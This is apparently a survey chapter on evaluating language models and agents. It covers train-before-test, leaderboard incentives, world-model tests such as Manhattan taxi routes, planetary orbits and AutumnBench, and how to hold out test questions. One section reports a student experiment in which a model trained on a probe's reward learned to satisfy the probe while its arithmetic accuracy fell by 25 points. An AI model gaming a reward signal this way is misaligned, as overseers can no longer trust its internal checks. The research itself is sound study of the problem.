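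They tested 56 language models, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, on GSM8K's school mathematics problems and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They compared models trained before and after November 2023, roughly when developers' technical reports began to mention such practices. Models trained with more computation tend to score higher, so the researchers allowed for this by fitting

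A = α max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

Here A is a model's accuracy, C is the computation used to train it, and r is the score from guessing. An older model's accuracy stays at r until log C passes a threshold c, then rises at a rate set by α. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is newer models' average lead over older ones trained with the same computation. This lead was about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

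The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same practice data for three passes. They used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from the training sets of other benchmarks for MMLU, and about 600,000 math problems for GSM8K. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, and the newer models' remaining lead on each test was too small to distinguish from zero.

To check the method, the researchers gave this practice to some of the older models. These models gained a lead over the other older models similar to the one newer models had. When the researchers then trained both groups on the practice data, the lead disappeared. Train-before-test can therefore remove an advantage known to come from practice. This was an easy case, though, because the researchers used the same data to create the advantage and to remove it.

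In another experiment, the researchers changed the format of the questions. On two other benchmarks, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, testers usually compare the probability a model assigns to each possible answer as a continuation of the question, without showing it a list of options. Newer models had no significant lead in this format, but they had a large one when the researchers listed the options and asked for a letter. On MMLU, which usually lists the options, the lead became insignificant when the researchers removed them. The newer models were probably better at multiple-choice questions, rather than more knowledgeable or more familiar with leaked answers.

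The GSM8K result is harder to interpret because training on 600,000 mathematics problems may teach a model mathematics as well as the style of the test. The older models could catch up after some extra training, but this doesn't show that the newer models had been no better at mathematics before it. Someone who needed a model to solve mathematics problems without further training would still have been right to choose a newer one.

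Equal practice also changed how the models ranked. On GSM8K, they moved 7.7 places on average, and one moved 21. A leaderboard based on scores without this practice is therefore a poor guide to which model will be best after fine-tuning.

### Whether different tests agree

If practice removes accidental advantages, different tests should rank models more consistently. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) examined this in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, using 24 benchmarks and 61 models of up to 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned a separate copy of every model on each benchmark's own training questions, making 1,464 copies in all.

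They measured agreement between two rankings with Kendall's tau. This statistic takes every possible pair of models and checks whether both benchmarks put the same one ahead:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs

Tau is 1 if two rankings are identical, near 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Without practice, the average tau was 0.52. If ties are ignored, this means that two benchmarks put about 440 of the 1,830 possible pairs of the 61 models, or 24%, in opposite orders. With practice, the average tau rose to 0.76, and the number of pairs in opposite orders fell by half, to about 220. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Between the two mathematics benchmarks, tau rose from 0.55 to 0.84.

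When every model gets the same practice, the ranking on one benchmark is a better guide to the ranking on another, which helps anyone choosing a model to fine-tune. But the benchmarks could agree without being valid. Most of them are multiple choice, so they might all be measuring how easily a model adapts to multiple-choice questions.

Zhang and colleagues have some evidence against this explanation. Before any fine-tuning, they measured how well the models predicted encyclopedia articles, forum posts and research papers from 2025, after all the models had been released. This measure involves no questions. For base models, which had not been trained to follow instructions, its rankings agreed with the benchmark rankings after practice at an average tau of 0.78. For models that had been trained to follow instructions, the average was only 0.51. Scores after practice therefore seem to reflect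 something broad about a base model, and not just its skill with a question format.

That breadth may be a drawback for studying a particular ability. After practice, a single factor accounted for 86% of the variation in scores, up from 70%, and models trained with more computation tended to score higher on it. A test of spatial memory that ranks models in nearly the same order as a medical exam may measure general quality well, but it provides little evidence about spatial memory itself.

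### Practice with one labelled example

The results of train-before-test can depend heavily on the practice data. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned copies of a small mathematics model on four data sets, using 1,000 examples from each. The copies' scores on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, differed by more than 16 percentage points. The choice of practice data could therefore easily favour one model over another.

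Wang and Heckel propose a method that needs almost no practice data. The model first trains by reinforcement learning on a single question with a known answer, which teaches it the format. It then practises on the test's own questions without their answers. For each question, it writes 32 responses, and the training rewards those that give the most common answer. If 14 responses give 12, nine give 15 and the rest give various other answers, the training rewards 12, even if 15 is correct.

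Practising on the test questions would normally make a score suspect. Here the model never sees the right answers, but it could still adapt too closely to those questions. To check, Wang and Heckel let several models practise on half of MATH500 and tested them on the other half. The models scored nearly the same on both halves. Changing the one labelled example changed the tested model's score by less than a point.

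Majority voting can fail badly if the model doesn't already understand the task. On a medical test with four possible diagnoses, a small model that skipped the first stage ended up answering "appendicitis" in 99.93% of its responses. Because its responses almost always agreed, the model earned nearly the full reward, but it scored 25%, no better than guessing.

In their main experiment, Wang and Heckel compared a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with versions that other researchers had fine-tuned to reason better. In the published results, the fine-tuned versions scored an average of 27.07 percentage points higher than the original. When Wang and Heckel gave all the models the same practice, the gap almost disappeared.

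A Llama model showed a similar pattern on MATH500. In published results, the original model scored 0.6% and a fine-tuned version scored 50.0%. After both had the same practice, they scored 40.5% and 46.3%, so the fine-tuned version's lead fell from 49.4 points to 5.8. Nearly 4 points of that drop came from the fine-tuned version scoring lower than its published result. The published scores come from other papers, so differences in how researchers ran the test may also have contributed.

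The DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, which had been trained by distillation (learning from the outputs of a stronger model), kept a consistent lead after practice. This suggests that distillation taught them something the practice didn't, and that giving every model the same practice doesn't erase every difference between them.

Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported improvements in reasoning are improvements in familiarity with the task. The practice may instead have improved the original model's reasoning, since researchers had made some of the fine-tuned versions in the same way, with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. Majority voting makes this less likely, because it gives the model no outside information about which answers are right and mostly strengthens what it already tends to do. Whichever explanation is correct, the original model needed very little supervision to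 make up most of the difference.

### Using practice to diagnose a failure

Practice can also help explain why a model fails a test. Researchers often build challenge sets, which resemble an ordinary test but add something that is difficult for models. A model may fail a challenge set because it lacks an ability, or only because its training included nothing similar. *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Schwartz and Smith, 2019) distinguishes these causes by training the model on a small number of challenge questions, then testing it on new ones and on the original test.

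They applied this to models that read two sentences and decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. One challenge set added the irrelevant words "and true is true" to the second sentence, which increased the first model's errors. The table shows the results after a small amount of practice.

| Challenge set | Challenge score | Original score | Likely explanation |
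|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant phrase added to second sentence | Recovers almost fully | Stays high | Missing practice |
| Spelling errors, or a much longer first sentence | Barely changes | Stays high | Missing ability |
| Reasoning about numbers | Recovers fully | Falls substantially | Narrow rules that fit the challenge set |

With the added phrases, one model needed only 100 examples to close more than 90% of the gap between its original and challenge scores. That was less than 0.03% of the size of its original training set, so the model had probably lacked practice rather than ability.

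The same model closed the whole gap on numerical reasoning with 100 examples, which is far too few to teach it arithmetic. Liu and colleagues found that three simple rules could answer over 80% of these questions correctly. In 35% of the questions, the second sentence contained "more than" or "less than", and in 95% of those it neither followed from the first sentence nor contradicted it. The model's scores on the original test fell, a sign that it had learned rules like these. *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) found a similar trade-off with questions about tables, where practice on altered examples raised scores on a challenge set but lowered them on the original tests.

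An agent in the four-room house could make the same mistake. Locking the door between the hall and the study separates four of the six pairs of rooms. If the agent practises only with that door locked, it can score 67% by learning to say that no two rooms connect. With the door open, the same rule would score zero. A developer who tests the agent only with the door locked might think it has learned how locks affect routes.

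Balancing the answers makes this shortcut less useful, and retesting the agent with the door open would expose it. Even then, a lack of improvement doesn't prove that the agent lacks the ability. It may need more practice or a better training method, so Liu and colleagues tried several amounts of practice before drawing a conclusion.

### What developers would do

If a leaderboard gives every model the same practice, developers have less reason to add more. Chen, Zhang and Hardt analyse this as a game in *Leaderboard Incentives* (2026). The leaderboard's designer first announces an amount of practice, Δ, that every model will receive. An ordinary leaderboard has Δ = 0. Each developer then chooses an additional amount, e, for its own model. A model of underlying quality q scores v(q, Δ + e). The developer's payoff is a reward that depends on the model's rank, minus the cost of the extra practice,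 c(e).

The main results need these assumptions:

- With equal practice, a better model scores higher than a worse one.
- Practice never lowers a score, but it helps less and less, and the score eventually levels off.
- The higher the target score, the more extra practice a worse model needs to match a better one, or at least the amount doesn't shrink.
- The cost of practice never falls as a developer does more of it, and it rises at least in proportion to the amount.
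- Developers know the quality of one another's models, and the tie-breaking rule doesn't favour worse models.

A Nash equilibrium is a situation in which no developer could do better by changing only its own choice. Chen and colleagues prove that in any such equilibrium, nobody does extra practice and the models are ranked by quality. It exists only if, for every model below first place,

c(e_r) ≥ R_(r−1) − R_r

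Here e_r is the extra practice the model in place r needs to overtake the one above it when no other model does any, and R_r is the reward for place r. In other words, the effort of overtaking must be at least as great as the value of the better place.

If this condition fails for even one model, there is no equilibrium. Suppose developer A has a better model than developer B, and first place is worth 10 more than second. B can take first place by spending 2 on practice, so it does, and A spends a little to regain the lead. B has now spent 2 for nothing, so it must either spend more or give up. A's model needs less practice to reach any given score, so B eventually gives up. A then no longer needs its extra practice and would prefer to stop paying for it, but once it stops, B can take the lead again by spending 2.

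Giving every model enough of the same practice ends this cycle, because further practice then barely helps. Chen and colleagues studied Qwen2.5 models of different sizes on Winogrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. They estimated that 18 extra training steps would be enough to change the ranking without equal practice, but that it would take at least 384,668 after every model had practiced for 3,000 steps. These estimates come from curves fitted to the models' progress, so the larger figure is only a rough guide.

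The paper's summary states that current benchmarks have no equilibrium, but the proof holds only if at least one place on the leaderboard is worth more than it costs to reach. This condition is plausible when models have nearly equal scores, but it won't hold for every benchmark. The proof also leaves out strategies in which developers choose at random between different amounts of practice.

The game also treats a model's quality as fixed, so extra practice can raise its score but never improve the model. That assumption fits a developer who teaches a model the quirks of a test, but not RWML's agents, which got better at household tasks by learning to predict what would happen next. A rule that discourages practice could also discourage this kind of useful learning.

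The basic model also reduces quality to a single number. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) instead considers developers that divide their resources among several capabilities and differ in how efficiently they improve each one. It finds that a shared benchmark can lead competitors to invest in the same capability, even when competition would otherwise encourage them to specialise.

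### What equal practice leaves open

Giving models equal extra practice doesn't make their total practice equal. If one agent has already answered 10,000 questions about houses and another has answered none, 1,000 more each brings them to 11,000 and 1,000. This removes the first agent's advantage only if practice beyond the first thousand or so makes little difference. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues acknowledge this assumption, and take older models catching up as some evidence that the models had enough practice.

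On two harder benchmarks, the older models didn't catch up. Practice reduced the newer models' lead by 19% on MMLU-Pro and by 33% on the hardest problems from MATH, but both leads remained statistically significant. One possible reason is that the practice wasn't similar enough to the tests. MMLU-Pro's questions have ten options, while most of the practice questions had four. When the researchers cut MMLU-Pro to four options, the lead that remained after practice fell from 2.4 points to 1.6 and was no longer significant. Another possible reason is that the newer models were better at difficult problems. When a lead remains after equal practice, the method alone can't show why. Practice on a task also doesn't necessarily remove an advantage that comes from leaked answers.

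Train-before-test also compares models without showing whether any of them has the understanding being tested. If two agents score 83% and 82% after the same practice, they are about equally good at the test, but both could be relying on the same shortcut, which they may even have learned from the practice. Because the method deliberately makes the test's questions familiar, a developer who wants to know whether either agent has a map of the house still needs a different test.

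Scores after practice also describe what a model could become, which matters to someone who plans to fine-tune it. But the score without practice matters more for a model that will be used unchanged, such as an agent that will work in people's homes as delivered, even if another agent could overtake it after a day of training. Zhang and colleagues recommend using both scores.

Fine-tuning usually requires access to a model's parameters, or at least permission to change them, and some commercial developers don't make this easy. The main experiments therefore used open models with at most 70 billion parameters, and it is unknown whether the leads of much larger models would shrink in the same way. The method also takes a lot of computation. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues needed about 10,000 hours of GPU time to fine-tune their models, compared with about 400 to test them. In one comparison,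 Wang and Heckel reduced the computation from 32 times that of ordinary testing to 6.6 times, but their approach relies on majority voting, which doesn't suit tasks such as writing code, where two correct programs can look different.

A simulator can supply plenty of practice questions, but two agents that receive the same questions about the same houses may not get the same practice, because each chooses where to walk. One may see every room while the other stays in the hall and has to guess most of the answers. The developer could show both agents the same recorded tour, which would make their practice equal but leave out exploration. If the agents explored for themselves, they would practice that skill too, but the better explorer would learn more from every question.

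## World-model tests that do not reuse the trained questions

An agent trained on a set of questions can do well on new questions of the same kind even without a world model. Researchers have therefore developed other tests for world models. These check whether an agent's answers are consistent with each other, what it assumes when it has to learn something new, or whether it can use what it found while exploring to reach a goal it didn't know about at the time.

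### Two routes to the same place

If an agent has a map, the moves it considers possible should depend on where it is, not on how it got there. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a test for models that generate sequences of moves. The test applies to worlds with a limited number of states and fixed rules for moving between them, such as street maps and board games.

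Suppose the four rooms of the house stand in a row from west to east: kitchen, hall, study, bedroom. An agent starts in the kitchen and can step east (E) or west (W). The routes E and EEW both end in the hall. After either route, the agent can continue with EE, through the study to the bedroom, but not with WW, because no room lies west of the kitchen. If the agent accepts EE after one route but rejects it after the other, it is treating the hall as two different rooms. Vafa and colleagues call this a compression error.

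A distinction error is the reverse, treating two rooms as one. The hall and the study each have doors to the east and west, so E and W are legal next steps in both, and a test that checks only the next step can't separate them. A test that checks two steps can, because EE is possible from the hall but not from the study, where the first step east leads to the bedroom and a second is impossible.

A model needs to avoid both kinds of error. One that accepts every move everywhere never makes a compression error, but it misses every difference between rooms. It can also score very well on a test of next moves. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a Connect-4 variant in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If the board has 1,000 rows, a program that picks columns at random, without using any information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of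 positions.

The main experiment used taxi rides in Manhattan, on a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each ride in the training data consisted of a start, a destination and a list of compass directions. One model learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes with some noise in the street lengths, and a third from random walks. In the table, "compression" is the average percentage of pairs of routes to the same state for which the model allowed the same continuations after both routes. "Distinction" is the percentage of continuations valid from one state but not another that the model accepted after a route to the first state and rejected after a route to the second.

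| | Shortest routes | Noisy shortest routes | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next turn is legal | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Probe finds current intersection | 91 | 92 | 99 |
| Compression | 10 | 5 | 50 |
| Distinction | 20 | 24 | 100 |
| Valid rides, no detours | 99 | 96 | 99 |
| Valid rides, 1% of turns replaced at random | 69 | 52 | 99 |
| Valid rides, 75% of turns replaced at random | 0 | 0 | 74 |

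The shortest-route model found the true shortest path for 97% of new pairs of start and destination, an excellent result by ordinary standards. But when the researchers replaced one turn in ten with another legal turn, only 8% of its rides stayed valid. The random-walk model, whose training routes covered far more of the city's out-of-the-way places, did much better. Still, only 51% of its rides stayed valid when the researchers replaced three quarters of its turns with the legal turn to which it assigned the lowest probability.

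The researchers also drew the street map implied by each model's rides. Their software added a false street only when no real one fit the ride. The random-walk model's map still had streets labelled "northwest" that ran east, and others that would have had to pass above other streets. To check whether occasional errors could explain this, the researchers corrupted the directions in correct rides at the same rate as the model's errors. The resulting map was much closer to the real one.

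To test an agent that has practised probe questions, a researcher could give it two different tours that reveal the same facts about a house and end in the same room, then check whether its answers match. An agent that always says the key is in the study would pass this test, but it would fail when the researcher compared two houses with the key in different rooms, because its answers should then differ.

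### A good map and a poor sense of position

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the activations of the random-walk taxi model and came to a different conclusion about its map. They could identify 99.6% of intersections from the activations with at least 90% accuracy. In 99.4% of cases, the model's representation of an intersection implied exactly the right set of legal moves. When they inserted the representation of one intersection and fed the model a move, the representation of the correct next intersection grew most for 77% of streets and was among the five that grew most for 93%.

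The model also used this map. The researchers changed its encoded position to an intersection next to the destination and checked whether its next turn would reach the destination from there. It did at least once for 99.3% of the intersections they could test, although "at least once" is a lenient standard.

According to Beckmann and colleagues, the model fails because it loses track of the taxi's position. It represents thousands of intersections in a fairly small space, so the representations overlap. When the signal for the taxi's true position is weak, the representation of another intersection can become the most active, and the model makes a turn that is legal there but not where the taxi is. This happens mostly on long rides when the taxi is still far from its destination, a situation that almost never occurred in training. Strengthening the signal for the true position, or removing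 the interference from other intersections, made illegal turns much less likely.

The model's activations placed both routes at the correct shared intersection in all 146 pairs examined from the compression test, including the 94 pairs that failed it. When the routes stayed the same but the destination was further away, the compression score fell from 98% to 17%. So the test largely measured how hard the rest of the ride was, not whether the model recognised that two routes led to the same place.

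This is strong evidence against the claim that the random-walk model has an incoherent map. It doesn't show that the two models trained on shortest routes have coherent maps, since they did far worse, and the failures under detours remain. An accurate map is also only part of a world model, which has to let an agent work out where it is. A compression error therefore shows that something is wrong but not what. Repeating the test with short, easy continuations would help to distinguish a bad map from a poor sense of position.

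The scores also depend on a cut-off, because a language model gives every move some probability. Vafa and colleagues counted a move as allowed if its probability was above 1%. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) proposes a test that uses adversarial sequences and doesn't need a cut-off.

### What a model assumes when it learns something new

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests for world models by fine-tuning a model on a small new task whose answers depend only on the state of the world, then looking at how it extends those answers to cases it hasn't seen. A learner with only a few examples has to rely on its own assumptions to generalize, so the way it generalizes shows what those assumptions are.

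In the house, a researcher could teach a copy of the agent that the route E, which leads to the hall, ends in a "blue" room and that the route EE doesn't, with the colours chosen arbitrarily. An agent that represents the hall as one place should then say that EEW also ends in a blue room, because it leads back to the hall. An agent with only a list of practised answers would have no basis for inferring this. The researcher would repeat the test with many random colourings, using a fresh copy each time, and count how often the agent gave the same colour to routes ending in the same room and different colours to routes ending in different rooms.

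The best-known experiment in the paper concerns planets. The researchers trained a model with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated sequences of planets orbiting suns. It predicted positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999 (1 would be perfect). Newton's law gives the force between a planet and its sun as

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. If the model had learned to predict orbits by working out something like this, a little training should have been enough to teach it to report the force. The researchers gave it 1% of the true forces in our own solar system, and its predictions for the rest were poor.

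They then trained it to predict the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems, and used a program that searches for formulas to describe its predictions. On five samples of solar systems, the program found five different laws, none of them Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which does not depend on distance. The individual formulas probably mean little, since the program had to fit a formula to bad predictions. But the program found the correct law every time from the predictions of a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

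The same test hinted at what such models learn instead. Models trained on the board game Othello tended to treat two different boards alike when both allowed the same next moves. When the researchers trained one to reconstruct the board, its reconstruction often had some pieces wrong but still allowed the right set of legal moves. The models had been trained only to predict the next move, and they had learned enough of the board to do that. The taxi model shows a milder form of this. It represents intersections with the same legal moves similarly but can still tell most of them apart.

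*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced the failure with planets to how the original experiment presented positions. The experiment cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own code, so the model had to learn which bins were neighbours. It learned this only roughly. A linear fit to the model's learned codes recovered the true coordinates with an R² of 0.86, and a circular orbit became four blurred clusters. Without accurate distances, the model had little chance of finding a law that depends on them.

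Liu and colleagues gave similar models plain coordinates and added noise to the training data to stop small errors from building up. The models learned to fit ellipses to the orbits, as Johannes Kepler had done. When the researchers also limited the models to the last few positions, the models developed representations of Newtonian forces. A model that sees many past positions can simply continue the curve, but over short time steps, a planet's last two positions are enough to determine the next one.

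So the original result doesn't show that this kind of network can't learn Newton's laws. The new experiment was easier, though, because each planet orbited a fixed centre with the same gravitational strength, so the models didn't have to account for different masses. The experiment also shows why a new task is informative. A model that continues ellipses and one that computes forces can both predict a planet's next position, and more questions of that kind may never distinguish them.

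As with an audit test, a developer would need to compare an agent trained on the questions with a copy trained without them. If the first agent learned a new task about the layout from fewer examples, the questions probably improved its map. If both needed the same number, the first agent's higher score on the practised questions would look more like skill at those questions than a better map.

### Exploring first and getting the goal later

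*Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test called WorldTest. An agent first learns the type of task it will face, but not the details. It then explores an environment for as long as it likes, with no goal or reward, and can reset the environment to its starting point. When it declares itself ready, it enters a modified version of the environment with a definite objective. The test scores only the agent's actions in this modified version, so it can compare people with any kind of AI system.

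AutumnBench puts this into practice with 43 small grid worlds, including simulations of plant growth and versions of strategy games. Each world comes with three tasks:

- **Filling in a hidden part.** The agent watches a partly covered sequence and chooses what belongs in the covered part of the last frame, from six options.
- **Detecting a change.** One of the world's rules changes during the test, and the agent has to report the first moment at which this shows. It gets partial credit for a late answer and none for an early one.
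- **Planning.** The agent has to bring part of the grid into a given arrangement, without being able to reset.

People scored 90.2%, and the best of the five models in the main experiment, OpenAI's o3, scored 27.5%. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 39.9% in a later check, with 19.8% for detecting changes, 44.2% for hidden parts and 55.8% for planning. For the human score, Warrier and colleagues took the 80th percentile of 20 attempts at each problem, to represent a person making an effort, while each model had one attempt. The gap between the models and a typical participant was therefore smaller than the difference between these scores.

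When exploring, people also reset every environment at least once and often repeated the same actions afterwards, which is a good way to find out what an action does. Claude 4 Sonnet never reset 31 of the 43 environments. Models tended to keep using the rules they had inferred while exploring, even when they detected that the test contradicted those rules.

The researchers included a program that had access to each world's true rules, but it still scored well below people on all three tasks. As with the taxi model, an accurate account of the world did not guarantee the ability to use it. A low score on AutumnBench could therefore come from poor exploration, a wrong world model or poor use of a correct one.

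ARC-AGI-3, a similar benchmark, puts agents into unfamiliar interactive worlds. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes a common failure in which a model learned the immediate effect of an action but built a false world model. Developers have released stronger models since Warrier and colleagues ran their tests, and these may do much better on AutumnBench.

### Training on the structure tests

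A developer could also train an agent to pass these tests. Some researchers already train models for the property that the compression test measures. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) train a model to predict its own next internal state from its current one and the next move. An ordinary language model can reread its whole history at every step, so its training doesn't require it to keep a summary of where it is. The extra loss encourages the model to keep one. The paper proves that if the model predicts both the next move and its own next state perfectly, its state contains everything in the history that matters for predicting the future.

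*Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that training a model to predict several moves ahead improves its compression score on the taxi benchmark. A further method raises that score again without lowering the distinction score. The paper also reports better resistance to detours, but its test replaces only 1% of turns, which is much milder than replacing 75%.

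Neither method trains on the test itself, so the compression score can still serve as a check. A more direct approach would penalise an agent whenever it answered differently after two routes to the same place. The agent could avoid that penalty by giving the same answer everywhere, so the developer would also have to train it to distinguish different places. With enough pairs of routes, some ending at the same place and some at different places, the agent might well learn the city. But its score would no longer show that it forms maps from ordinary experience. To test that, the developer would have to use a city the agent hadn't practised in.

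The same applies to learning new tasks. An agent that practises thousands of random colourings of one house has to learn which routes end in the same room. That is real knowledge of the house, but the result wouldn't show whether the agent had already learned it from its earlier training on questions.

WorldTest is harder to spoil through training, because it can put the agent in a new environment each time, and Warrier and colleagues keep some of their problems private. A developer could still train an agent on the same three tasks in similar grid worlds, which would make a high score weaker evidence about how the agent explores a house. All of this is inferred from how the tests work, since no one in these experiments trained an agent on the tests and then checked what the scores still measured.

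### Rewarding what a probe reads inside a model

Probes that read a model's activations can't distort its training unless the training depends on their outputs. Two experiments from 2026 used probe outputs as a reward. They concern factual claims and arithmetic, not maps of an environment, but they show how a probe can remain reliable or become unreliable once a model trains on its outputs.

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) at Goodfire aimed to reduce false statements in long answers by Gemma 3, a language model with 12 billion parameters. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model with web search, first checked claims in Gemma's answers. The researchers then trained small probes to predict those verdicts from Gemma's activations. During Gemma's training, one set of probes flagged doubtful claims, and Gemma kept, withdrew or corrected each one. Another set scored the withdrawals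 and corrections, and those scores formed part of the reward.

The probes that gave the reward read the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processed the new text. So the model in training could raise its reward only by writing something different, not by changing its own activations.

The complete system made 58% fewer false statements than the original model. Most of the reduction came from inserting corrections into answers as they were being written. This made the rest of each answer more careful, which accounted for 35 percentage points, and the corrections themselves accounted for 13. Without monitoring, the trained model made 10% fewer false statements. The untrained model with the same monitoring and inserted corrections made about 31% fewer.

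Prasad and colleagues checked several ways the result could be misleading. The trained model made almost as many factual claims per answer as before (63.4 against 63.6), so it hadn't simply become vaguer. Its scores on nine of ten standard benchmarks changed by no more than a point, and the tenth fell by two. The reward probes also chose equally good corrections when run on the trained model's activations instead of the frozen copy's. The main weakness is that Gemini both supplied the labels and graded the evaluation, so a consistent mistake could have affected both. The researchers audited its verdicts by hand to reduce this risk. They also warn that the probes might not remain reliable under more training.

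Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) got a very different result in *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, a student project for a Stanford course on reinforcement learning. They used a model with only 0.5 billion parameters, which had to combine three or four numbers to reach a target. Their probe read the model's activations just before it gave an answer. Given one correct and one incorrect attempt, the probe scored the correct one higher about 98% of the time.

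They tried several uses of this probe. An exact checker could determine whether each answer was right, so they could compare the probe's score with the truth. The table gives accuracy in percent. The rows use different starting models and scoring methods, so figures are comparable only within a row.

| Use of the probe | Comparison | With the probe |
|---|---|---|
| As the whole reward, before and after training | 57.2 | 32.1 |
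| To pick the best of 16 finished attempts | 54.9 | 67.0 |
| Multiplied by the checker's reward | 58.3 | 61.1 |
| To pick which 4 of 8 attempts to learn from | 58.3 | 59.8 |

When the probe was the whole reward, its average score rose from 0.45 to 0.99 while accuracy fell by 25 percentage points. The model had learned to produce answers with features the probe associated with correctness, whether or not the answers were correct, so by the end the probe's score was almost useless for judging the model's arithmetic.

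The more limited uses caused no such collapse. Multiplying the two scores works because the checker gives a wrong answer at most 0.1, so the product stays low even when the probe gives a perfect score. The small gains in the last two rows weren't statistically significant when Yeung and Ramaswamy counted only one attempt per problem. They also describe a use in which the probe sets only the baseline for comparing attempts, while the checker still determines the reward. They argue that this is safe by construction, but they didn't test it.

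All of the limited uses during training kept the exact checker, so they offer little help where no checker exists. That is where a reward from inside the model would be most valuable. Picking among finished attempts doesn't need a checker, but it improves the choice of answer without improving the model.

It isn't clear why direct reward failed in one experiment and worked in the other. Goodfire's reader stayed frozen, whereas the students replaced theirs with the latest version of the trained model at each round. Goodfire also multiplied the probe's score by ratings of whether the text was readable and on topic, and used a much larger model. Any of these differences could matter, and neither experiment varied them one at a time. In both experiments, the researchers could tell whether the readings were still valid only because they had another way to check the answers.

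To improve an agent's world model, a developer could reward the agent when a probe can read its position. Results from the taxi model suggest that this might achieve little. On the rides used to draw the model's map, a probe could already identify the taxi's current intersection with 99% accuracy, but the model still made an illegal turn on 8.5% of those rides.

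## Keeping a question set usable for both training and testing

A developer can train an agent on questions about its world and still learn something from the agent's score by keeping some of the material out of training. The simplest method is to split the questions into training and test sets in advance. Developers can also generate new environments, limit how often anyone consults the test questions, or replace the questions as the agent improves. These methods require different amounts of effort and support different claims about the agent.

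### What to hold out

A held-out question is one that never influences the agent's training or the choice of which version to keep. In the four-room house, a developer could hold out any of the following.

| Held out | Example | What a high score supports |
|---|---|---|
| Single questions | Practise "where is the key?", test "where is the lamp?" in the same house | The agent knows facts about this house that it didn't practise |
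| Wordings | Test "which room has the key in it?" | The agent doesn't depend on the exact words, but may have memorised the answer |
| Question types | Practise locations, test routes | What it learned about this house serves more than one type of question |
| Environments | Same question types, new houses | It can answer these types of question in houses from this generator |
| Kinds of task | Practise questions, then have it fetch the key in a new house with the usual door locked | It has a world model that it can use in ways it didn't practise |

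Splitting a question set by single questions can easily put the same fact in both training and testing, because one fact can produce several questions, as it does in Task2Quiz. If each fact produces two questions and a developer puts a random 80% of the questions into training, about 80% of the test questions will cover a fact that is also in training. The developer should therefore keep all the questions about one fact on the same side of the split. A more informative test holds out conclusions that follow only from several practised facts. For example, an agent that has practised questions about which rooms share a door, but none about longer routes, has to combine two doorways to work out that one can walk from the hall to the bedroom.

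Holding out whole houses avoids twins but makes the score less precise. Suppose a developer holds out 100 houses with 20 questions each. An agent that gets lost in one house will probably miss many of the questions about it, so the 2,000 answers aren't independent. If the correlation between answers about the same house is 0.2 (an invented figure), the 2,000 questions give as much precision as 2,000/(1 + 19 × 0.2), or about 417, independent ones. At a score of 70%, the margin of error is about 4.4 points instead of 2.

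Keeping whole kinds of task out of training supports the broadest claim about what an agent understands. *The Animal-AI Environment* (Beyret, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2019) describes a simulated arena with food, walls, ramps and boxes, and 300 tests modelled on experiments with animals. Entrants in the accompanying competition could train their agents on any arrangement of these objects, but the organisers kept all the tests secret until it ended. AI researchers usually train an agent on many mazes and test it on new ones from the same generator. As Beyret and colleagues point out, people who study animals usually want to know what an animal does the first time it meets a type of maze, and would treat practice on similar mazes as a flaw in the experiment.

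Keeping the tests secret makes a failure harder to interpret. In one classic test of spatial memory, a rat looks for food in a maze with eight arms, and going back down an arm it has already emptied suggests that it has forgotten. A rat can already see and steer, but an agent may not be able to, so if an agent fails, the researcher also needs to know whether it can reach food that it can see in an arm, which takes the same movements but no memory. The secrecy also works only once, because the next team can train on any test that the organisers have revealed.

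### Generating new environments

A developer who uses a simulator can generate more houses as needed. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) measured how many different environments an agent must train in before it does as well in new ones as in familiar ones. They built Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games in which software generates the levels. They trained agents for 200 million steps on between 100 and 100,000 levels of each game, then tested them on other levels.

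Agents trained on few levels did much worse on new ones in almost every game, and closing the gap took as many as 10,000 levels. In many games, adding levels beyond a certain point also raised the score on the training levels, even though a larger training set is normally harder to fit. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that the variety acted as a curriculum, in which learning some levels helped the agents with others.

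Variety can have this effect because it makes memorising expensive. Suppose that storing the answers for one house takes up a units of a network's capacity, and that a general method for mapping any house takes up b units. For N houses, memorising costs N × a, while the general method costs b however many houses there are. The general method is cheaper once

N > b / a

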